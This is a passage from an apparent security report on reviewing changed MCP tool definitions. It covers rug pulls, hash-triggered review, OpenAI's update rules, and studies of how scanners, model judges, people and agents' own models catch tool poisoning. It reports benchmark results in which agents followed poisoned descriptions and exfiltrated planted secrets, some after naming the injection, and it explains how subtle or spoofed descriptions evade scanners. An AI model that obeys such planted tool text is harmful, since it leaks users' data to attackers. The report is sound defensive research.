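Most of these silent changes are also less alarming than the term suggests. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes (3,242) had one. These short descriptions mainly help people find the server. The host moves are more serious, because calls then go to a different machine under the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again after a host change. This would take little of their attention, because there were only 441 such moves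 in the eleven months since the registry's first record.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. Many developers presumably publish a server, notice a mistake and correct it within hours, which doesn't affect someone who installs the server three months later. Kraishan therefore goes too far in inferring that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day.

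In the census, servers with silent changes also had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from Kraishan's code scanner. The scanner was right in only 56% of a hand-checked sample, and Kraishan suggests that careless development explains both the changes and the flaws. Silent changes are therefore a reason to look at a server's code sooner, but they are weak evidence of bad intent.

The best evidence on changes to tool definitions themselves comes from *MCPEvol-Bench*, by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers from npm, about 18 per server, and compared the tools in the first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The most common changes in these packages were changed descriptions and added tools. A company that approved a server's first release and later moves to the latest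 one can therefore expect fewer than half of its original approvals to still match the tools. The time between the first and latest versions varies, so this share can't be converted into a number of reviews per month.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary changes disrupt agents. They had a language model revise the code of 123 servers to imitate the real histories, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the revisions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The changes were simulated and not meant to cause harm. A reviewer who checks a new definition only for malice may therefore approve one that breaks the company's invoicing, so the review should include a run of the usual tasks.

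### Hash triggers and periodic sweeps

A company with many servers might save effort by reviewing the ones that change most. The registry's history gives this some support. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The entries for three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some field and 3.3% changed their description.

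Bharti then tested the idea on later data. He ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%. This group included about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, compared with about 5% for a random selection of the same size. Past changes therefore helped predict later ones, but the ranking still missed most of the servers whose descriptions changed.

The reason is that few servers have a history of changes. A server that changed its description in the first half of the observation period had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the second half, against 2.8% for the others. But in the data used for one of the rankings, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description, and a 5% budget covers 609, nearly all of them. Any further places go to servers with no recorded changes, which the ranking cannot order by risk. Also, roughly half of all description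 changes occurred on servers that arrived after the ranking was made, and new servers change more often than old ones.

Bharti therefore prefers to review an entry whenever its hash changes, whatever its history, and to sweep the whole catalogue periodically as a backup. Comparing hashes takes almost no computation, so there is no need to guess which servers to compare. For the registry's roughly 19,000 entries, hash changes would trigger 39 description reviews a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 a day, and a monthly one about 630.

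The sweep also catches mistakes in the trigger. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 stored verdicts applied to text that publishers had since replaced. In 379 of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. A hash trigger connected to the same old copy would have missed these changes, so a sweep must fetch everything afresh to catch them.

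A small company can estimate its own load from Bharti's rate of 2.04 description changes per 1,000 entries a day. With 50 servers, this gives

(2.04 / 1,000) × 50 × 30 ≈ 3 changes a month.

If all 50 servers had been in the registry for ten weeks or more, the rate for older entries, about 0.7 changes per 1,000 a day, would give only one change a month. Both numbers count changes to the short registry descriptions. Tool definitions contain far more text, and `send_email` alone has several fields that a developer might reword, so a company that pins definitions probably has more changes to review. Nobody has yet published a daily rate of changes to tool definitions.

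One person can easily handle three reviews a month. If 200 employees each have to approve the same changes in their own client, they will see 600 prompts a month, and most of them will know less than the single reviewer would. Sharing one reviewer's decision through a lock file saves more attention than choosing carefully which changes to review.

### Rules in force

Browser extensions provide an older model for re-review. When an update to a Chrome extension asks for permissions that carry a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Updates within the existing permissions install without a prompt. Users therefore see few prompts, each about something the extension couldn't do before, but the permission categories are broad. Under a similar rule for agents, a tool with permission to send email could add a `bcc` field without anyone's approval. MCP would also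 first need a standard way to declare permissions. The NSA notes that the protocol doesn't support exchanging role-based permissions when a connection starts.

OpenAI runs a directory of plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and has changed its policy on updates. Under the earlier rule, quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum (*Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*), tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" after publication. Developers had to resubmit the whole app to change them. ChatGPT kept using the old descriptions until OpenAI had approved and released the new version, according to a reply in another thread (*Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*).

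The current rule, in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, replaces resubmission with continuous review. OpenAI fetches each server's tools, compares them with the published definitions and treats different changes differently:

| What the developer does | OpenAI's response | What users have until then |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a tool | Removes it as soon as a scan detects the deletion | The old definition |
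| Adds a tool | Publishes it after automated checks | No access to the new tool |
| Changes a definition | Replaces the old one after automated checks | The old definition |
| Changes only the server's code | Requires no review if the published contract still holds | The new code takes effect at once |
| Moves to a new host | Requires a new plugin with a full review | The existing plugin |

The scans run daily, and developers can request one after an update, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. If the checks hold a change back, the developer sees the held definition beside the live one and can correct the held one or appeal to the review team. Each tool passes or fails separately, so a problem with `send_email` wouldn't delay a harmless improvement to `search_mail`. An incomplete check doesn't count as approval, even if it has found nothing wrong.

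Under this system, users of the office assistant's plugin would keep the old `send_email` while the checks ran. If the change passed, `bcc` would appear for everyone automatically. OpenAI may well be right that the argument is honestly described, but it can't know that one customer's address-book rule tests only `to`. The host rule is stricter and goes further than Kraishan's proposal to ask for consent again. The rule on server code leaves the largest gap, because OpenAI stores the approved definition but not the program behind it.

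The switch from resubmission to continuous review gets legitimate fixes to users sooner and greatly reduces the reviewing OpenAI's staff have to do. But a person may never look at a changed tool unless the developer appeals or a user complains. Whether the benefits outweigh that risk depends on how many harmful changes the automated checks miss, and OpenAI gives no error rate for them. OpenAI can remove a plugin at any time without notice, which limits how long one it knows is harmful stays available.

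Other directories do less after the first listing. The official MCP registry accepts a new version of an entry without reviewing its tools. Marketplaces for coding agents can pin a plug-in to a reviewed commit. Updates are then held back until someone changes the pin, provided the agent checks that it has received the pinned commit.

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA criticises "poor approval workflows" and warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval. Users may not learn of the change, whether it is malicious or benign. But the NSA's recommendations don't require a changed tool to be approved again. The NSA advises organisations to audit server code under their strictest review profile, keep an inventory with versions and patch history, and compare regular network scans to find new or modified services, but an organisation could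 do all of this and still let `bcc` through.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, includes tool poisoning and tampering with dependencies in its top ten MCP risks, a list still in beta. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to the list's entry on tool poisoning, calls for a review whenever a tool's description or behaviour changes. A company can use hashes to detect changes to descriptions, but it mostly can't meet this recommendation for the behaviour of a hosted server, because the client has no reliable way to notice when it changes. The guide partly makes up for this by also recommending that companies monitor tools as they run and restrict the destinations that servers can reach.

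### Approval fatigue

Reviewing every change becomes harder to sustain as requests pile up. A post on trackr.live reports that changes on servers still under development are the most common reason security teams turn off alerts for changed tools, typically in the second month. Developers edit the tool descriptions on these servers all day, and each edit sets off an alert. The post presents this as practical experience and gives no data. Invariant Labs made a consistent observation about users who choose "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop. Neither source measures how carefully people review changed tools, and that evidence is missing.

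Inattention is almost reasonable, given how rarely tool definitions seem to contain openly malicious instructions. Kraishan searched 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 code repositories for openly written instructions to the model, such as orders to conceal an action from the user, and found none. Kraishan's upper limit for such poisoning is 0.027% of servers, calculated from all 14,353 scanned servers, although the scanner recovered tool definitions from far fewer. With the 4,238 repositories as the base, the same formula gives 0.09%, which is still tiny. The search could miss disguised instructions, and it covered definitions at only one moment, so it provides little evidence about the share of changes that are harmful.

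Suppose, as a guess, that one change in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who handles three a month would then see a harmful one about once every 28 years. Someone who approved everything unread would almost never regret it, so experience would reinforce the habit. The company has to give reviewers fewer changes to read and choose the ones where their judgement matters, because telling them to be vigilant won't fix this.

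Tiered review is the usual way to do that. A program sorts each change by what it newly allows, and only some changes go to a person:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| A tool disappears, or a schema accepts fewer values | Automatic, with a record |
| A description or argument description has new wording | A person reads the difference, possibly in a monthly batch |
| A new argument can carry data to an outsider, as `bcc` can | The person responsible for the assistant, together with the rules |
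| A new tool that changes data, a new host, or a tool newly labelled read-only | That person and a security reviewer |

In Progent's tests, only 6% of the rule changes were expansions that needed approval, which is some evidence that this kind of sorting reduces the work. Those were policy changes, though, and changes to tool definitions are harder to sort. New wording was among the most common kinds of change that Liu and colleagues found, and a program can't approve it automatically, because a harmful instruction would also arrive as new wording. The client can safely postpone these reviews, since calls based on the old description still work. The model can keep the old text until the monthly batch, or indefinitely if nobody needs the new one.

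A calculator's code can get less scrutiny than the code for `send_email`, since a calculator with no access to mail can't send any. But the two tools' descriptions need equal care because of shadowing, where one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, unless the company gives the risky tools to a separate agent.

### Waiting periods and security fixes

A company can also wait before accepting a new release, in the hope that somebody else discovers a malicious one first. The wait delays repairs too. Let *q* be the chance that a release is malicious, and *s*(*d*) the share of malicious releases that someone exposes within *d* days. Let *r*(*d*) be the chance that, during those *d* days, attackers use a flaw against the company that the release would have repaired. If both kinds of attack cost the company the same, waiting pays as long as

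*q* × *s*(*d*) > *r*(*d*).

Nobody has measured how often MCP server releases are malicious or how quickly the malicious ones are exposed, so the figures here are invented. If one release in 10,000 is malicious and half of those are exposed within a day, waiting a day before updating avoids a malicious release about once in 20,000 updates. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of being attacked that day through a flaw the update repairs is below 1 in 20,000. The chance is probably below that for most routine updates, but it is certainly higher when the flaw is already under attack.

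How the two sides change with the length of the wait is more certain than how large they are. Registries remove many hijacked packages within hours, so *s*(*d*) rises steeply at first and then flattens, while exposure to unrepaired flaws keeps growing. This favours a short wait, such as pnpm's default of one day.

A review queue needs a deadline, and someone to take over when it passes. Otherwise a change can wait indefinitely because the reviewer is on holiday or the change looks tedious, whereas a fixed waiting period expires by itself. The worst delays are those with no end date, as with the vulnerable Log4j versions that people were still downloading years after the fix. The NSA calls the ability to respond quickly to new risks critical to using MCP securely.

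Most companies will also want a faster process for urgent security fixes. An update should qualify only if an independent source has issued a security advisory, since anyone, including an attacker, can write "urgent security fix" in release notes. This rule will miss some fixes, such as the Plugin4Shell fix in Claude Code, which came without an advisory.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by treating code and definitions separately. It can install the mail server's new release after a day, with any repairs, and keep giving the model the old definition of `send_email` until someone has reviewed `bcc`. This works whenever the new code still accepts the old calls. Sometimes the repair is a change to the tool list, as when the maintainers of the MCP project's Git server deleted a flawed tool. A client that kept the old server running until a reviewer had approved the deletion would have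 kept the flaw. Removals should take effect at once, as they do in OpenAI's directory after a scan, even if that causes an agent to fail a task.

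## How reliably scanners, people and models spot a harmful tool definition

Suppose the new version of `send_email` adds the `bcc` argument and also rewords the description to include an instruction to the agent. Reviewing the definition helps only if the reviewer recognises that instruction. A pattern scanner searches the text for suspicious wording, such as a command followed by a web address. A model judge is a language model that reads the definition and judges whether it is harmful, without using the tool. A person can read the definition on an approval screen. If these reviewers miss the instruction, or nobody has set them up, the agent's own model may still refuse to follow it.

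A reviewer can miss a harmful tool definition or flag a harmless one. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of harmful definitions that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless definitions that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both rates and on how common harmful definitions are.

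### The agent's own model

In 2025, the agent's model was a poor last line of defence. The MCPTox benchmark tested 20 agents on 1,312 poisoned cases built on 45 live servers. Attacks succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases, and even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3%, according to Huang and colleagues. MCPTox counted an attack as successful once the model had written the harmful call, even if no tool then ran.

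In a study that appeared in November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli let the agents' tool calls run. They tested every combination of 18 models, 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents) and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 trials. One of the 12 frameworks was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a baseline. In each trial, the agent connected to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with a poisoned tool. The user's request was harmless. The researchers had planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to act as the attacker's address.

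They counted an attack as successful if this web server received a request, or if the agent ran a call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, or that read a planted file. By this standard 2,113 of the 9,215 trials with a verdict succeeded, or 22.9%. The evidence was stronger in some of them than in others:

| Strongest evidence | Trials | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |
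| The web server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent ran a harmful call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Proven theft therefore occurred in only 2.8% of trials. That figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 trials the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. A second full run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

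The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic's recent models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. The lowest rates may also understate the risk. All 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so similar text may have been in a model's training data, and the scenarios stayed the same for every model. An attacker who adapted to Claude Fable 5 would probably succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

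Models often resist a poisoned tool description without reporting it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the description in 223 of the 522 trials where the attack failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 17 of 453. In the other trials, the user got no explicit warning and so would have had no reason to remove the tool. A warning doesn't guarantee safety either. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

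Some harmful tool definitions contain nothing for a model to refuse. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, studied tools that imitate a legitimate tool and do their damage in code that the agent can't inspect, so the description only has to make the agent choose the imitation. When an automated search was used to find persuasive wording, GPT-5 chose the attacker's tool in up to 92.1% of tests. The successful descriptions read like slightly boastful product copy, as do many descriptions by honest developers.

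### Why the frameworks don't check

The framework mattered much less than the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed for reasons unrelated to reading tool descriptions. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to stop 14 of the scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call the attacker wanted. Smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which may sidestep training that used ordinary tool definitions.

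Shaikh and Montaruli list rug pulls, in which a tool definition turns harmful after approval, among their 25 attack types, but their results by type don't include a separate success rate for them. In their code audit, they found that none of the frameworks compares a new tool list with the previous one, so these definitions get no more scrutiny than ones that were harmful from the start.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all five came back rejected:

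| Recipient | Subject | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software kit | Rug pulls | The application should review tool calls, since the attacker controls the notice of a change |
| LangChain | Unchecked text from servers | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides |
| LangChain | Tool calls that skip schema validation | The software works as intended |
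| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changed schemas | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation calls servers trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet an outside server as they would any outside service |

These reasons are better than the five rejections alone would suggest. A malicious server can leave out the change notice, so the notice can't protect anybody. A library that edited descriptions might break legitimate tools. Microsoft and deepset are also right that a user who installs a malicious server has a larger problem than its descriptions, because the server's code can do harm too. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

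However, the argument from trust holds on the day of approval but not for a change six months later. A client that compares hashes can detect such a change without notice from the server and without having to judge the text. Reviewing tool calls in the application, as the MCP maintainers propose, can't replace this comparison, because a poisoned definition can lead to a call that looks ordinary. LangChain's second answer means that developers who build on the library can't assume it checks MCP calls against the schema, so they have to add the check or rely on the server.

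### Pattern scanners

Shaikh and Montaruli also built the kind of scanner that they think frameworks should include. It has three checks, and it rejects a scenario if any of the scenario's descriptions fails one of them. They tried it on their own 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers:

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
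| Wording that looks like an instruction | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| All three together | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Every detection came from the instruction check. In the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, the attacker's text was somewhere other than the description, such as in a tool's results, or its wording didn't match the scanner's patterns. One of the missed instructions was written in invisible characters, but this miss matters little because no model followed the instruction in 209 trials.

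Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that name another tool for a good reason. For example, the description of the office assistant's `send_email` could include "Use search_mail first if you don't know the address." Shadowing relies on similar sentences, so a rule that targets it will always flag some helpful descriptions. Deleting the rule would remove most of the false alarms, but probably also much of the detection.

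Scanners that developers already use did no better in other tests. Dai and colleagues tested three that combine rules with a trained or general-purpose model, using tools from real MCP servers. All three caught every description that contained a conspicuous tag familiar from published attacks, but none caught more than 2.1% of any of the four other kinds of manipulated description. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's mcp-scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered tool did harm and 16.3% of the sessions in which no attack took effect. On those figures, a flag does not help predict whether harm will follow. The comparison may slightly understate the scanner's accuracy, because a poisoned definition should be flagged even if the model ignored it.

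### How common poisoned definitions are

A scanner's count of harmful tools is only as good as its precision. Kraishan measured this for the registry census in *Same Name, Different Server*, whose scanner searched the servers' source code for eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 for each of the seven kinds that the scanner had found, and multiplied each observed share by the measured precision:

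| Weakness | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Passing on a caller's access token | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unchecked requests to outside addresses | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
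| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The pooled precision was 0.56. The scanner was nearly always right about missing version numbers, which are visible in a single line. Command injection depends on whether a value reaches a shell, which a text pattern can't establish. Five out of six of those findings were wrong, so the raw rate of 1.06% overstated the problem about sixfold.

The scanner found no openly worded case of tool poisoning, the eighth weakness, in 14,353 servers. Copies of the well-known demonstrations are therefore rare in the registry, but this is weaker evidence that poisoning in general is rare. Kraishan couldn't measure this detector's precision because there were no findings to check, and the pooled figure of 0.56 doesn't cover it. The detection rate is also unmeasured. If the detector caught only 44% of poisoned definitions, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner did,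 the upper limit for poisoning among repositories with readable tool definitions would rise from 0.09% to about 0.2%.

Remote poisoning is even harder to rule out, because the census covered source code on GitHub and a hosted server may run code that nobody has published. About a third of the registry's servers had no code that Kraishan could scan. An attacker has reason to publish no code, or to publish clean code and run something else.

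Other counts vary widely. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six cases of suspicious descriptions in the server directory mcp.so, four of which were proofs of concept. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 100. Kraishan suspects that such gaps arise partly because studies calibrate their detectors differently. Checks of individual cases favour the low figures. For *MalTool* (2026), two researchers inspected 200 real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicitly malicious behaviour in any.

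### False alarms when harm is rare

Let π be the share of changed definitions that are harmful. The precision of a scanner is then

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Nobody knows π, so assume that 1 changed definition in 1,000 is harmful. With Shaikh and Montaruli's rates, *s* = 0.444 and *f* = 0.072, the scanner would sort 100,000 changes like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
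| Harmful | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 7,200 | About 92,700 | 99,900 |

Only one flag in 163 would be correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 600 hours to find 44 harmful definitions, and would still miss 56.

The result is approximate. The detection rate comes from one set of 45 scenarios, and other attacks would give a different rate. It also counts whole scenarios, which contain an average of about two descriptions, while the false-alarm rate counts single descriptions. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, since nine flags out of 125 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 13%. Despite these uncertainties, false alarms would vastly outnumber correct flags. Even if a scanner caught all 100 harmful definitions, only 1.4% of its flags would be correct at the same false-alarm rate. At the present detection rate, it would have to raise only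 one false alarm per 2,250 harmless definitions for half its flags to be correct.

This also makes it less surprising that none of the 200 tools inspected in *MalTool* were malicious. If one flag in 163 is correct, a sample of 200 should contain about one malicious tool, and the chance of finding none is nearly 30%.

Scanners look more precise in tests because test sets contain so many attacks. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), 485 of the 1,440 tool descriptions were malicious. On that mixture, a scanner with Shaikh and Montaruli's rates would have a precision of 76%, compared with 0.6% in the example above. To interpret a precision figure in a product brochure, a buyer therefore needs to know what share of the test set was harmful.

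The burden of false alarms depends on who has to read them. A marketplace with 100,000 changes would need staff to review its false alarms, but the small company with three changed descriptions a month would get only two or three a year. Its real risk is trusting a clean result too much. Under the same assumptions, a definition that the scanner passes still has a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. Scan results are therefore better used to decide which changes to read first than which to skip.

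### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise a harmful instruction in wording that no rule anticipated. The best comparison with human judgement comes from agent skills, which are files of instructions for an agent. They aren't MCP tool definitions, but both are text that a stranger writes and a model obeys. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the three scanners that a large public skill registry uses. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without access to the scanners' verdicts, and then settled their disagreements. The results, weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills, were:

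| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Fixed rules | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The model found almost three times as many of the problem skills as the fixed rules did, with four times their rate of false alarms. The annotators flagged any skill that deserved a person's attention, a much broader category than malicious skills, so these rates shouldn't be used directly in the calculation for harmful definitions. But they do show that a model judge isn't necessarily more precise than fixed rules.

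Combining the scanners has limited benefit. Across the registry, they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed, and all three flagged only 446. Among the skills in the pool that none of them flagged, an estimated 24% deserved a review.

A model judge detects deceptive tool descriptions much more reliably when the deception is blatant. Dai and colleagues tested one on the same five kinds of manipulated description that they had used on the other scanners. It caught 90.1% of those with the conspicuous tag and 85.3% of those that openly ordered the agent to choose the tool, so it was much better than most rules at recognising a direct order in new wording. It caught 0.1% or less of each of the three subtler kinds, which only promoted the tool.

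Model judges also flag legitimate tools that need powerful capabilities. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes the false positives of Cisco's scanner to a judge that reads tool descriptions but not code. A legitimate tool for deleting files sounds dangerous to such a judge. But access to code doesn't by itself make a model reliable. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a model working alone searched 100 servers for security flaws, and only 64 of its 126 reports were correct.

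A company might instead ask a model what a tool can do, as tiered review requires, and leave people to judge whether the tool is malicious. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on this task. The model read each tool's name, description and schema, and labelled it with actions such as reading, sending, spending or deleting. Three people had labelled the same tools. On 100 new tools, chosen to include many difficult ones, the model got the main action right for 90% and the complete set of actions right for 69%.

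Yan then simulated a user who forbids one type of action at a time. The model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Passing uncertain cases to a person reduced the 14% only to 11%, because most of the wrong labels came with high confidence. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. All the tools had ordinary, honest descriptions. A malicious author could write a description that misleads the model or contains instructions to it, so these error rates are probably the best case.

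### People at approval screens

There are no good studies of people reviewing tool definitions. In particular, no published study seems to have measured trained reviewers comparing an old definition with a new one, as re-review requires. Two experiments from 2026 come close in different ways.

Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online and showed them sets of six descriptions of the same tool, one genuine and five manipulated. Participants ranked the descriptions in each set from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The genuine descriptions had an average rank of 4.03. The two kinds of manipulated description with an obvious tag or a direct order averaged 2.57 and 2.68, and only these differed significantly from the genuine ones. The other three kinds averaged between 3.81 and 4.00.

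The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't prove that nobody can spot the subtler kinds of harmful definition. It also overstates human reviewers' ability in one respect, because the participants knew they were looking for something suspicious, unlike an employee who wants to send an invoice. Still, untrained people tended to notice a crude instruction when they saw the whole text, which is a reason for approval screens to display exactly what the model will receive.

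Yan's main experiment tested approval of actions. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying access to an airport lounge. Each prompt explained the action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238).

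Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everybody let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. The share falls to 32% if the phone call is excluded. The participants also had no real money or mail at stake, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Users are unlikely to do better with a changed tool definition, which is harder to judge than any of these actions because the text is technical and the harm comes later, in another task.

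Another group of 44 participants had help from a model, which read the user's task and each proposed action in advance. In this small set of 18 actions, the model let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task and three false alarms. The participants approved 142 of the 308 unrequested actions referred to them, or 46.1%. Their prompts described each action neutrally and gave no recommendation. Explaining why the model had objected might have changed some of those decisions, but Yan didn't test this.
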